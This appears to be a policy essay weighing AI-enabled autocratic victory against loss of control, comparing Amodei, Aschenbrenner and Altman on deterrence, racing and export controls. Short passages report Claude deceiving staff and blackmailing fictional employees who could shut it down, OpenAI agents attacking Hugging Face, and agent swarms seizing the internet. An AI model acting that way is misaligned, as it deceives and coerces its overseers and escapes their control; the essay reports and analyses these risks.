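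His argument depends on how much each side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage, but it shifts to the defender if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

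Even a tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects production to become cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 because the price includes so much engineering and testing, while its parts may cost only a few thousand.

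Rivals would also see thousands of satellites going up, and could build more missiles or negotiate. They would have less warning if AI made better use of intelligence that a government already collected. Winter-Levy therefore asks whether AI progress would turn into military advantage faster than threatened states could adapt. He and Lalwani accept that dangerous periods of vulnerability could open if AI went from below human level to far above it in months, so their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about speed.

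The attacking government would also have to be willing to take the risk. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. That might depend on how much damage the president would accept. Many academics think that a strike destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal would be useless, because the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A dictator who didn't have to answer to the survivors might accept more risk than an elected leader, or he might care mainly about his own survival.

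Even a false belief that deterrence was failing could be dangerous. Earlier workshops by RAND (2020) concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals think it can do as on what it can actually do. A frightened government might let junior commanders launch weapons, which would protect its ability to retaliate but make accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

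### Domination without a nuclear strike

A state might be able to dominate its rivals without destroying their nuclear weapons. Amodei worries that a country could use a drone swarm, gambling that its victim would not start a nuclear war in response. He also imagines a takeover through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate.

Winter-Levy replies that nuclear crises depend less on overall strength than on which side cares more and will run more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States faces firm limits on what it can make Russia do. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still cannot coerce it on matters it considers vital. Economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations have a poor record against nuclear states.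 AI could make all of these more effective, but a nuclear power would be most willing to fight if an attacker tried to conquer it.

But most countries have no nuclear weapons. They depend on their own forces or on an ally's promise to risk nuclear war for them, and Taiwan has no such formal promise. An autocracy well ahead in AI might therefore conquer or intimidate much of the world without having to locate any nuclear-armed submarines. That would not be a decisive advantage, which has to work against nuclear powers too, but it would still be a disaster for many of those countries.

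### Would an autocracy use its advantage?

Amodei's critics also question whether repression at home is evidence of aggression abroad. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the American magazine Current Affairs, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. It focuses instead on which countries are aggressive, and says that the United States has a far worse record this century than China.

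Amodei's case against the Chinese government rests mainly on its AI industry, its political system and its surveillance, none of which shows that it wants to conquer anyone. Aschenbrenner addresses its intentions more directly. In *Situational Awareness* he admits that he doesn't know what the CCP intends, but points to its threats to take Taiwan by force and its desire for a world order centred on China. The threat to Taiwan is evidence of aggression, but it is weaker evidence of a plan for world conquest because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China.

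Research on regime type and war gives some support to both sides. Democracies almost never fight one another, but they have fought many wars against other kinds of state. Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that autocracies in which civilian colleagues could hold the leader to account were about as cautious in starting conflicts as democracies, while personal dictators and military rulers were more aggressive. This supports Current Affairs' view that "authoritarian" is too broad a category. But if Aschenbrenner is right that Xi Jinping is a dictator for life, China has moved towards the more aggressive kind of autocracy.

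Weeks's findings also suggest that AI could make a cautious autocracy more reckless abroad. A leader who can lose office after a failed war has a reason to avoid starting one. If AI protected him from removal by his colleagues, he would have less to fear from failure.

The best-known example of a state that alone had a decisive weapon is the United States after 1945. It did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says this was partly because its leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate an attack. A dictator with AI police would have less reason to worry about the public, though he might be just as reluctant to start a war.

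## How the essays weigh autocratic victory against loss of control

A government that slows its AI work to keep control of it gives its rivals time to catch up, while one that hurries to stay ahead has less time to make its systems safe. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that these two aims are in "genuine tension". Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Altman all warn of both autocratic victory and loss of control, but none of them says how much more of one risk he would accept to reduce the other. Their priorities show only in the order in which they list the dangers, the words they choose and the remedies they want.

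### Amodei's five risks

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses five risks in this order:

1. Autonomy risks: AI systems act against people on their own account.
2. Misuse for destruction: terrorists or other small groups use AI to kill on a huge scale.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a government or company uses AI to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: AI causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
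5. Indirect effects: rapid progress changes biology, daily life or people's sense of purpose in harmful ways.

Amodei arranges the risks in logical order rather than by importance. He discusses terrorism before the seizure of power, yet he writes that people should worry about the latter "likely substantially more so". His discussion of terrorism starts by supposing that AI does what people want, and his discussion of economics starts by supposing that people have dealt with the security risks. Dictatorship comes after autonomy because a dictator needs an AI that obeys him. Amodei never says whether he fears dictatorship or disobedient AI more.

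Amodei gives different kinds of evidence for loss of control and autocratic victory. He rejects the classic argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he thinks it assumes an AI with one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He worries instead that some of a model's many odd behaviours will be both persistent and destructive. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude deceived employees after receiving training data which suggested that the company was evil, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. For autocratic victory, he cites the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP) record, including its AI surveillance of Uyghurs, and its second place in AI. He calls misalignment a real risk, though not a probable one from first principles, and uses the phrase "existential imperative" only for keeping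 the CCP from the lead.

In January Amodei proposed stronger action against China than against autonomy risks. He wanted the United States to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and datacentres to the CCP immediately. For autonomy risks, he wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and problems, with stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew stronger. This difference may reflect the drawbacks he saw in each remedy more than the size of each danger. He called chip controls simple and mostly effective, but feared that clumsy safety laws would waste time and cause a backlash.

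Amodei's emphasis had changed by September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* opens with a list of AI's risks that includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not autocracy. The essay treats autocracy as a danger of not building AI, which could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei also writes that in 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In January he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

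### Aschenbrenner's single remedy

Aschenbrenner calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem. He is more worried that a country in a hurry would fail to solve it in time. He also writes in *Situational Awareness* that "on the historical view" the greatest existential risk from AGI is new means of mass death. He reasons that each dollar has bought more destruction as technology has advanced, and that humanity barely survived the Cold War. This danger is separate from the other two, since new weapons could kill billions without an autocracy in the lead or an AI out of control. History also offers little evidence about how mass death compares with losing control of superintelligence, which has never existed.

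Aschenbrenner mostly doesn't have to choose between the dangers, because he thinks a lead protects against all of them. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months to check that it could control its systems and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave it four months behind. He expects a government in that position would almost certainly keep racing, and that even a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". He thinks a safety treaty with China is fanciful while the race is close.

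A lead over China helps prevent loss of control only if the United States is willing to slow down and give up some of that lead. A president who had been told for years that a few months could decide the fate of the free world might refuse to give up six months, especially if nobody could be sure how far behind China was.

### Altman's changing warnings

In May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post called *Governance of Superintelligence*. They wrote that superintelligence might pose an existential risk and proposed an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced AI projects. They also suggested that countries could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. They named no rival country. Fourteen months later, in the Washington Post, Altman described a choice between democratic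 and authoritarian AI, with "no third option" (Fortune, 2024).

Altman's *Three Observations* (February 2025) mentions authoritarian surveillance only briefly, and in the same sentence he accepts that AGI safety will probably require some unpopular limits. In *The Gentle Singularity*, four months later, he proposes solving alignment first and then making superintelligence widely available.

Altman raises other worries in his interviews and speeches. In October 2025 he was more concerned about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that sets out to take over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* reports that he called the democratization of AI "the only fair and safe path forward" at an AI summit in India in February 2026. In August he criticized people who were so nervous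 about the risks that they would trade "a lot of liberty for safety", TechRadar reported. A few weeks later he told an interviewer that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

Altman named both dangers in mid-September 2026, in two posts on X that NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly* quotes at length. He warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI", which he called unacceptable. He also warned that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, which could be "extremely dystopian", and that one country or AI laboratory could become too powerful.

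Altman's second danger includes more than an autocratic victory. It resembles Amodei's third risk, which also covers abuses by democracies and AI companies. An American president or OpenAI itself could bring about the danger Altman describes, and a larger American lead might make it more likely. In 2024 he had presented American leadership as the protection against authoritarian AI.

Altman's emphasis varies with his audience. He stressed an American-led coalition to readers in Washington and wide access to AI at a summit in India. But he wrote the September posts after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and just after Amodei had called for a slowdown, so he may simply have become more worried about control.

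### Equally bad, equally likely or equally urgent

People who present two dangers together may mean that they are equally bad, equally likely or equally urgent, which are separate claims. A house fire is worse than a burst pipe, but a burst pipe may be more likely, and if the pipe is already leaking, it is more urgent.

None of the three writers argues that autocratic victory and loss of control are equally bad. Amodei comes closest, since he calls both "existential" and ends his January essay with the fear that humanity could "succumb to slavery and destruction". Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies lose the race "we risk it all", but his remark about mass death suggests he considers killing on that scale worse than dictatorship. Altman wants to avoid both of the dangers he describes and doesn't compare them.

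The essays give even less support to the idea that the two outcomes are equally likely. None of them gives a probability for either. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default within China, but he calls a worldwide dictatorship, the outcome comparable to a worldwide loss of control, only an "alarming possibility". Aschenbrenner thinks both dangers depend on what the United States does. He expects China to catch up through theft unless American laboratories improve their security, and he expects safety to suffer if the race is close.

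All three writers treat both dangers as urgent, though not always equally. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down before crucial secrets leaked in the next 12 to 24 months, but he expected the hardest safety decisions to come later, once AI was improving itself. Amodei demanded faster action on China in January and on loss of control in September. Altman's firmest promises in September also concerned control: outside auditors, and a written safety case before any large training run that OpenAI expects to increase capabilities significantly. He offers less against concentrated power. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said on a podcast that it was better to have several competing AI efforts, but competition is also one of the pressures that make companies hurry.

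### A worked example

Suppose a government can either race or pace its AI development. The probabilities below are invented, and none of the writers has endorsed them.

| Policy | Autocratic victory | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5% | 20% |
| Pacing | 15% | 8% |

Count the harm from loss of control as 1 and the harm from autocratic victory as *w*. The expected harm is then 0.05*w* + 0.20 from racing and 0.15*w* + 0.08 from pacing. Racing is better only if

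0.05*w* + 0.20 < 0.15*w* + 0.08, which means *w* > 0.12/0.10 = 1.2.

The government should race only if it thinks autocratic victory would be more than 1.2 times as bad as loss of control.

Now suppose pacing cuts the risk of losing control only from 20 to 17 per cent. The threshold falls to 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. Someone who thinks autocratic victory is half as bad as loss of control should then race, even though loss of control is still more likely than autocratic victory under both policies.

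The threshold is the amount by which pacing reduces the risk of losing control, divided by the amount by which it raises the risk of autocratic victory. The overall level of each risk doesn't affect it. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how bad a dictatorship would be, but disagree about whether to race because they have different estimates of how much pacing would change each risk.

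In his September essay, Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. If pacing cut the risk of losing control by 12 percentage points and raised the chance of autocratic victory by only two, the threshold would be 6. In January he had argued that autocracies would keep going if the democracies slowed down, which would make the rise in the chance of autocratic victory larger. The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". If he is right, nobody yet has good grounds for assuming that rise would be large.

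Others in the debate do not weigh the two dangers against each other. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. His statement gives loss of control no weight. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, that rules out reckless racing no matter how bad an autocratic victory would be, but it leaves open how much risk counts as reckless.

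The example also leaves a lot out, including war, a seizure of power inside a democracy, and the benefits people would lose by waiting for AI. It treats China's behaviour as fixed, whereas a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, has two players who respond to each other and allows for doubt about whether a decisive prize exists. The invented numbers are also far more precise than anyone's knowledge. Changing one of them from 8 to 17 per cent reversed the advice for everyone whose *w* lay between 0.3 and 1.2, and no one can estimate the effect of a slowdown to within nine percentage points.

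### Extinction and lasting tyranny

Choosing a value for *w* is a moral judgement, made harder because loss of control could mean several things. AI might kill everyone, but Altman also describes people gradually ceding the future to far more capable systems until, as he put it on the podcast, "we can't get it back". People might then live comfortably with no say in what happens to them, much like the subjects of a mild dictatorship.

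If loss of control means extinction, the usual reason for thinking it worse than autocratic victory is that extinction is permanent. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time. Survivors of a dictatorship that falls after two centuries could also rebuild.

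On this view, *w* depends heavily on the chance that the dictatorship is permanent. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, a temporary one would be a hundredth as bad, and an autocratic victory has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Then *w* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, which is too low to justify racing in either version of the example. *w* passes the lower threshold of 0.3 only if the chance of permanence is above about 29 per cent. A reader who doubts that AI could lock in a regime has much less reason to race, even if they expect the regime to be monstrous while it lasts.

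Permanent tyranny could also be worse than extinction if it made most lives not worth living. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020) that sadistic or psychopathic leaders who controlled advanced technology could cause enormous suffering. If permanent tyranny were three times as bad as extinction, the same one-in-ten chance would raise *w* to about 0.31. The possibility of such suffering may be the best moral argument for giving autocratic victory a high weight. But the argument applies to the cruellest regimes, and an autocracy whose machines did all the work might have little reason to make its people miserable. The permanence that Aschenbrenner objects to would be a serious loss even under a kind ruler, though most people would probably rather live under one for ever than have everyone die.

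Parfit's argument also counts the loss of people who would otherwise have been born. Some philosophers deny that anyone is harmed when a happy life never begins, so for them extinction is mainly the death of the eight billion people now alive. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would oppress many times that number of actual people. On this view, *w* could exceed 1 even if the tyranny eventually fell.

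An autocrat who wins the race may also lose control of his AI. Suppose this happens in 40 per cent of autocratic victories, and that someone considers an autocrat who keeps control 0.2 times as bad as a loss of control. The average harm of an autocratic victory is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52, which is enough to favour racing in the second version of the example. So a person who fears AI far more than dictators may still have good reason to stop a careless dictator from building it first. Aschenbrenner suspects that China would take fewer precautions than the United States. But a ruler whose safety depends on obedient machines has strong reasons to be careful, and Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other kind of national strength.

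### Mowshowitz's criticism of Amodei

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Amodei gives loss of control too little weight. His *On The Adolescence of Technology* objects that "autonomy risks" is too polite a name for AI taking over or killing everyone, and that it gives readers who would rather not listen an excuse to ignore the risk. He is also puzzled that Amodei, after describing unbreakable repression at home, writes that "worse yet" countries could use AI to gain power over other countries. Mowshowitz points out that countries have used most new technologies for that purpose, and he thinks the United States is the most likely to try to impose its will with AI. He finds it curious that Amodei ranks AI companies only fourth among the actors who might seize power.

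His main complaint is that Amodei offers only "a slight moderation" when, he believes, the world is on a path "likely to kill literally everyone". He also thinks Amodei underestimates what would follow the country of geniuses, because its members would immediately start building much more capable AI. People might already have lost the power to decide by the time governments were arguing over who owned the datacentre.

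Mowshowitz also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, on the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic held that it should act as if alignment might turn out to be very hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. But in January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments took much more significant action. He applies a different standard to autocracy. He thinks nuclear deterrence might still work, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. If a small chance of disaster justifies precaution against China, it should also justify precaution against misaligned AI.

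Amodei's best reply is that the two precautions have different drawbacks and effects. Refusing to sell chips to China costs democracies some revenue and slows a rival, and Mowshowitz himself supports it. If only democracies slowed down, they might lose their lead and still leave everyone exposed to a misaligned AI built elsewhere. Someone who is sure that AI is more dangerous than any dictator still has to show that a particular slowdown would reduce the danger. Amodei's mild wording also matters less than it seems to, since he plainly discusses an AI that decides to exterminate humanity.

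The reply is weaker against the complaint about evidence. Amodei did respond to stronger evidence when he called for a slowdown in September, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. But that evidence came from a failure that happened to do little damage, and a more capable swarm might not have left time to respond. Mowshowitz had also complained that Amodei's January essay didn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later. The outside evaluators Amodei now wants inside every leading AI company would supply part of that capacity, and he could have asked for them in January without slowing anyone down.

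## The entente strategy: a coalition of democracies in the lead

Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner all want a group of democracies, led by the United States, to build the most advanced AI before any autocracy can. Amodei calls this the "entente strategy", from the French word for an understanding between states. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, probably within a few years.
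2. If an autocracy led in it, the result would be a catastrophe.
3. Democracies can't rely on a treaty to prevent that.
4. Democracies should therefore take the lead themselves and keep it.

Altman treats the first step as obvious, while Aschenbrenner argues for it at length, citing growth in computing power and more efficient algorithms. Amodei largely assumed it in October 2024, when he described what powerful AI could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defends it with a decade of evidence that AI improves predictably as companies add computing power and training.

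Amodei and Aschenbrenner also argue for the second step, describing how AI could automate repression and create runaway military leads. Altman only asserts it, in a few sentences of his July 2024 newspaper article. He predicts that authoritarian regimes with a lead in AI would force foreign companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. These would be serious abuses, but governments already do such things, and the abuses fall well short of a permanent dictatorship.

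Amodei argued against relying on a treaty in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Congress can put all American AI companies under the same law, he said, but the United States and China live in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them. He thought treaties might make AI 10 per cent safer, and that governments should take that gain. He believed two superpowers would stop only if they saw very convincing evidence that AI threatened every country, and he didn't think anyone had such evidence yet. Aschenbrenner adds that a treaty would be unstable, because each side would fear that the other could break it and win within months. Altman doesn't make this argument, and his article asks for continuing dialogue with China.

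The conclusion goes further than the first three steps require, since democracies could prevent an autocratic lead by keeping pace. Amodei wants them to lead because an even race leaves neither side time for safety, and because he fears that whichever side gets ahead could keep extending its advantage. The conclusion also assumes democracies would not abuse their lead, although Amodei wants legal limits on how they use AI at home.

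### The stick and the carrot

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that the coalition get ahead by securing its supply chain, building larger AI systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. Even a temporary advantage might be enough. The coalition would then use its AI to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick. It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which he calls the carrot, to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

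The coalition could offer other countries a great deal if Amodei is right about the technology. He thinks AI could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within 5 to 10 years. As more countries joined to get these benefits, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain, giving up competition with the democracies to get the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy.

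Amodei also hopes the strategy would change countries from within. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI inherently favours democracy. But if democracies controlled the most powerful systems, they could supply information and AI services that autocrats could not block. He gives the example of Srđa Popović, who helped to overthrow Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to rally people against a dictator. Every dissident could have access to an AI far more skilled at this. Amodei also expects better health and education to increase support for democracy.

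If everything worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and many people shared Francis Fukuyama's belief that liberal democracy had triumphed for good. Amodei knows they were wrong, and points out that American policymakers expected free trade to liberalize China, which it didn't. He hopes that this time superior AI would make the democracies' advantage last. He doesn't explain what would happen if one of the leading democracies stopped being a democracy after the advantage had become permanent.

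Amodei writes in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper that sets out roughly the same plan, from RAND, an American research institute. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. In a later RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, and they write that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, attributes the entente strategy to both Amodei and RAND and calls it fundamentally flawed.

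### What export controls are for

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amodei published in January 2025, compared a world with two AI powers to a world with one. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both China and the United States would have such AI. He feared that China would then pull ahead even from an equal start, because it had a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the technology, at least for a while, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead last.

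Amodei told ChinaTalk that he preferred export controls to simply moving faster because speeding up leaves less time to make AI safe, whereas controls extend a country's lead by holding its rival back. Like Aschenbrenner, he suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. He still expected to need some acceleration, and he admitted that the whole approach "may be futile".

Export controls could serve this purpose without stopping every chip. Amodei expected some smuggling and cited an estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase of that size is much harder to hide.

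Amodei is especially worried about sales of chip-making equipment, because a factory can go on producing chips for years, and each chip can train one model after another. He was less immediately concerned about Chinese companies renting computing power in Western datacentres, since the owner can cut them off at once, although they would keep any model they had already trained. By May 2026 Anthropic was treating such rentals as a loophole that the government should close. American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and Chinese companies were reportedly training their main models in South-East Asia.

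The government also has to keep revising the rules. In 2022 it restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia's H800 complied by exchanging data more slowly, but engineers found ways to train models on it anyway. The government extended the rules to cover the H800 in 2023, after many had reached China. Amodei then wanted a ban on the H20 as well. That chip is poorly suited to training but good at running finished models, and the newest training methods involve running a model a great deal.

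These measures are meant to work for a few years. Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chip-making within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI took until 2040, the controls might lose most of their effect before the coalition had much to bargain with.

### From containment to membership

In January 2026 Amodei put much more emphasis on coercion. He wanted democracies to supply AI to their armed forces and intelligence services, and he considered helping Ukraine and Taiwan a high priority. The intelligence services would use AI "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition with a dominant position in AI could then contain autocracies. He also proposed an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and thought some uses of AI for surveillance, propaganda and war should count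 as crimes against humanity.

Amodei's list of defences against autocracy includes no offer to share the benefits of AI with an autocracy that cooperates. He even raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official reading this would struggle to find a reason for his government to cooperate. Passages like this are also why Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

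In May 2026, Anthropic described the contest as having four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI throughout the economy and government, supplying AI to the rest of the world, and keeping society stable while AI changes the economy. It considers the first the most important, but not sufficient. In its first scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The lead attracts partners and talented researchers to the coalition, and the coalition's growth strengthens the lead. In the second scenario, China is only a few months behind, uses AI more effectively in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI to much of the developing world.

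In the first scenario the United States has tightened export controls, and in the second it has failed to. The paper includes no scenario in which the United States tightens controls and China catches up anyway, perhaps with its own chips, or in which the United States gets its two-year lead and uses none of it for safety work. By leaving these out, Anthropic makes American policy look more decisive than it may be.

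The paper also changes the purpose of the lead. In 2024 Amodei hoped that the adversaries would eventually give up competing. Anthropic now expects a continuing contest, not a race with a finish line. It hopes that a large lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing in talks on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. This aim is more modest and more plausible, because China could make concessions on particular issues without accepting permanent inferiority.

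In June 2026 Amodei gave the fullest description of the coalition. Its members would:

- share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries
- coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks
- spread the benefits of AI, for instance by approving new drugs under common rules
- defend one another with AI, including drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence
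- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it
- cooperate on unemployment and other economic disruption

The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards. Amodei's 2024 proposal required countries to support the promotion of democracy in return for the benefits. Under the June terms, an autocracy could perhaps join if it gave up the most repressive uses of AI. Amodei promises that members would keep full authority over their own affairs, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule about how they police their citizens. He doesn't say who would decide whether a member had broken the rule, or how anyone would check.

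### Altman's coalition and Aschenbrenner's Project

Altman made four proposals in July 2024. American companies and the government should protect AI models and training data from theft. The United States should build many more datacentres and power stations, and train more AI researchers and engineers. It should also set a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips and data can go into datacentres abroad. Finally, the world should create new institutions to set norms for AI, with a role for poorer countries.

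There are options besides democratic and authoritarian AI, although Altman introduced these proposals by claiming there was "no third option." Several powers could have comparable AI, a few companies could control it, or nobody could control it. His fourth proposal also fits poorly with such a stark choice, since he writes that the new norms will require engagement with China.

Altman's incentives are more specific than those Amodei offered in 2024. Countries that kept to democratic AI rules could draw on an investment fund to expand their computing capacity, and their developers would have access to open-source models. Altman also suggested ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, as a possible model. The US government created it in 1998 and gave up its last formal supervision in 2016. ICANN shows that a leading country can hand over control of an important technology, though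 domain names never gave the United States a decisive military advantage.

Aschenbrenner thinks private companies should not control superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that the US government will start a national programme, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. The companies might remain as contractors or join a venture with the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build aircraft for the armed forces. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would help build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Aschenbrenner puts more weight than Amodei on stopping theft. He doubts that chip controls alone would hold China back, because it can make its own usable chips and build power stations quickly.

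Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of partners. Close democratic allies would help develop superintelligence, as Britain helped develop the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. A wider group, including non-democracies, would receive its peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use it to attack them. In return, these countries would not build their own superintelligence, and would accept safety rules and limits on military uses. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would make a similar offer to China, with a guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs.

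| Plan | How the coalition stays ahead | Offer to other countries | Offer to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Government project, strict security against theft | Peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack, if they don't build superintelligence | Similar terms and non-interference, once the US is sure to win |
| Altman, July 2024 | Security, datacentres, clearer export rules | Open-source models and an investment fund | Dialogue on norms |
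| Amodei, October 2024 | Rapid scaling, limits on rivals' chips | Benefits in return for supporting democracy | The same benefits if they stop competing |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Chip ban, AI for defence and intelligence | Help for democracies under attack | Containment |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Tighter controls, less distillation, AI exports | American AI | Talks, with the US in a stronger position |
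| Amodei, June 2026 | Shared supply chain, mutual defence | Membership with economic and security benefits | Possible membership if they reject AI repression |

### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Amodei calls his bargain "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, and Aschenbrenner makes the same comparison. President Eisenhower announced that programme at the United Nations in 1953. Nephew and Bowen (2025) write in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age* that he wanted to reduce both the danger of nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspected nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the exchange more formal. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed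 not to acquire them and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The programme also helped some countries towards a bomb. Canada gave India a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Brennan writes in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that the early guardrails against misuse were weak and that countries built up today's protections gradually over 70 years. Amodei's coalition would have to build similar protections in the few years he considers critical.

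Political scientists disagree about the overall effect. Matthew Fuhrmann, in "Spreading Temptation" (2009), found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller, in "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argued that these programmes made secret weapons work easier to detect and gave countries more to lose from sanctions.

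Miller's second reason supports the idea of a carrot, since a country that depends on the coalition's AI would also have a lot to lose. But countries gave up the bomb because of pressure as well as benefits. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to end their weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963, but no one can say how much of the difference is due to Atoms for Peace.

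The comparison with Atoms for Peace is weakest on the point that matters most to the entente strategy, persuading the main rival to stop competing. Atoms for Peace was a bargain with countries that didn't have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept competing. The Soviets later helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons because they too wanted few countries to have them. That is a precedent for the United States and China jointly keeping dangerous AI from third parties while continuing to compete with each other.

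Dangerous uses are also harder to separate from peaceful ones with AI than with nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but they have no similar measurement for a model that can design both medicines and pathogens. The coalition could avoid part of this problem by sharing the medicines but not the model.

### Would China accept?

The most favourable account of the strategy is *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, by the political analyst Anders Corr. He thinks the strategy's original contribution is its order of events. Democracies would first offer China the civilian benefits of AI if it ended its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. They would then use the same technology to defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build their own movement for democracy. Corr wants the G7 and NATO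 to set up a task force to begin within months. He admits that the plan may sound unlikely, and says it depends on democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI and on AI becoming as capable as its boldest forecasters expect.

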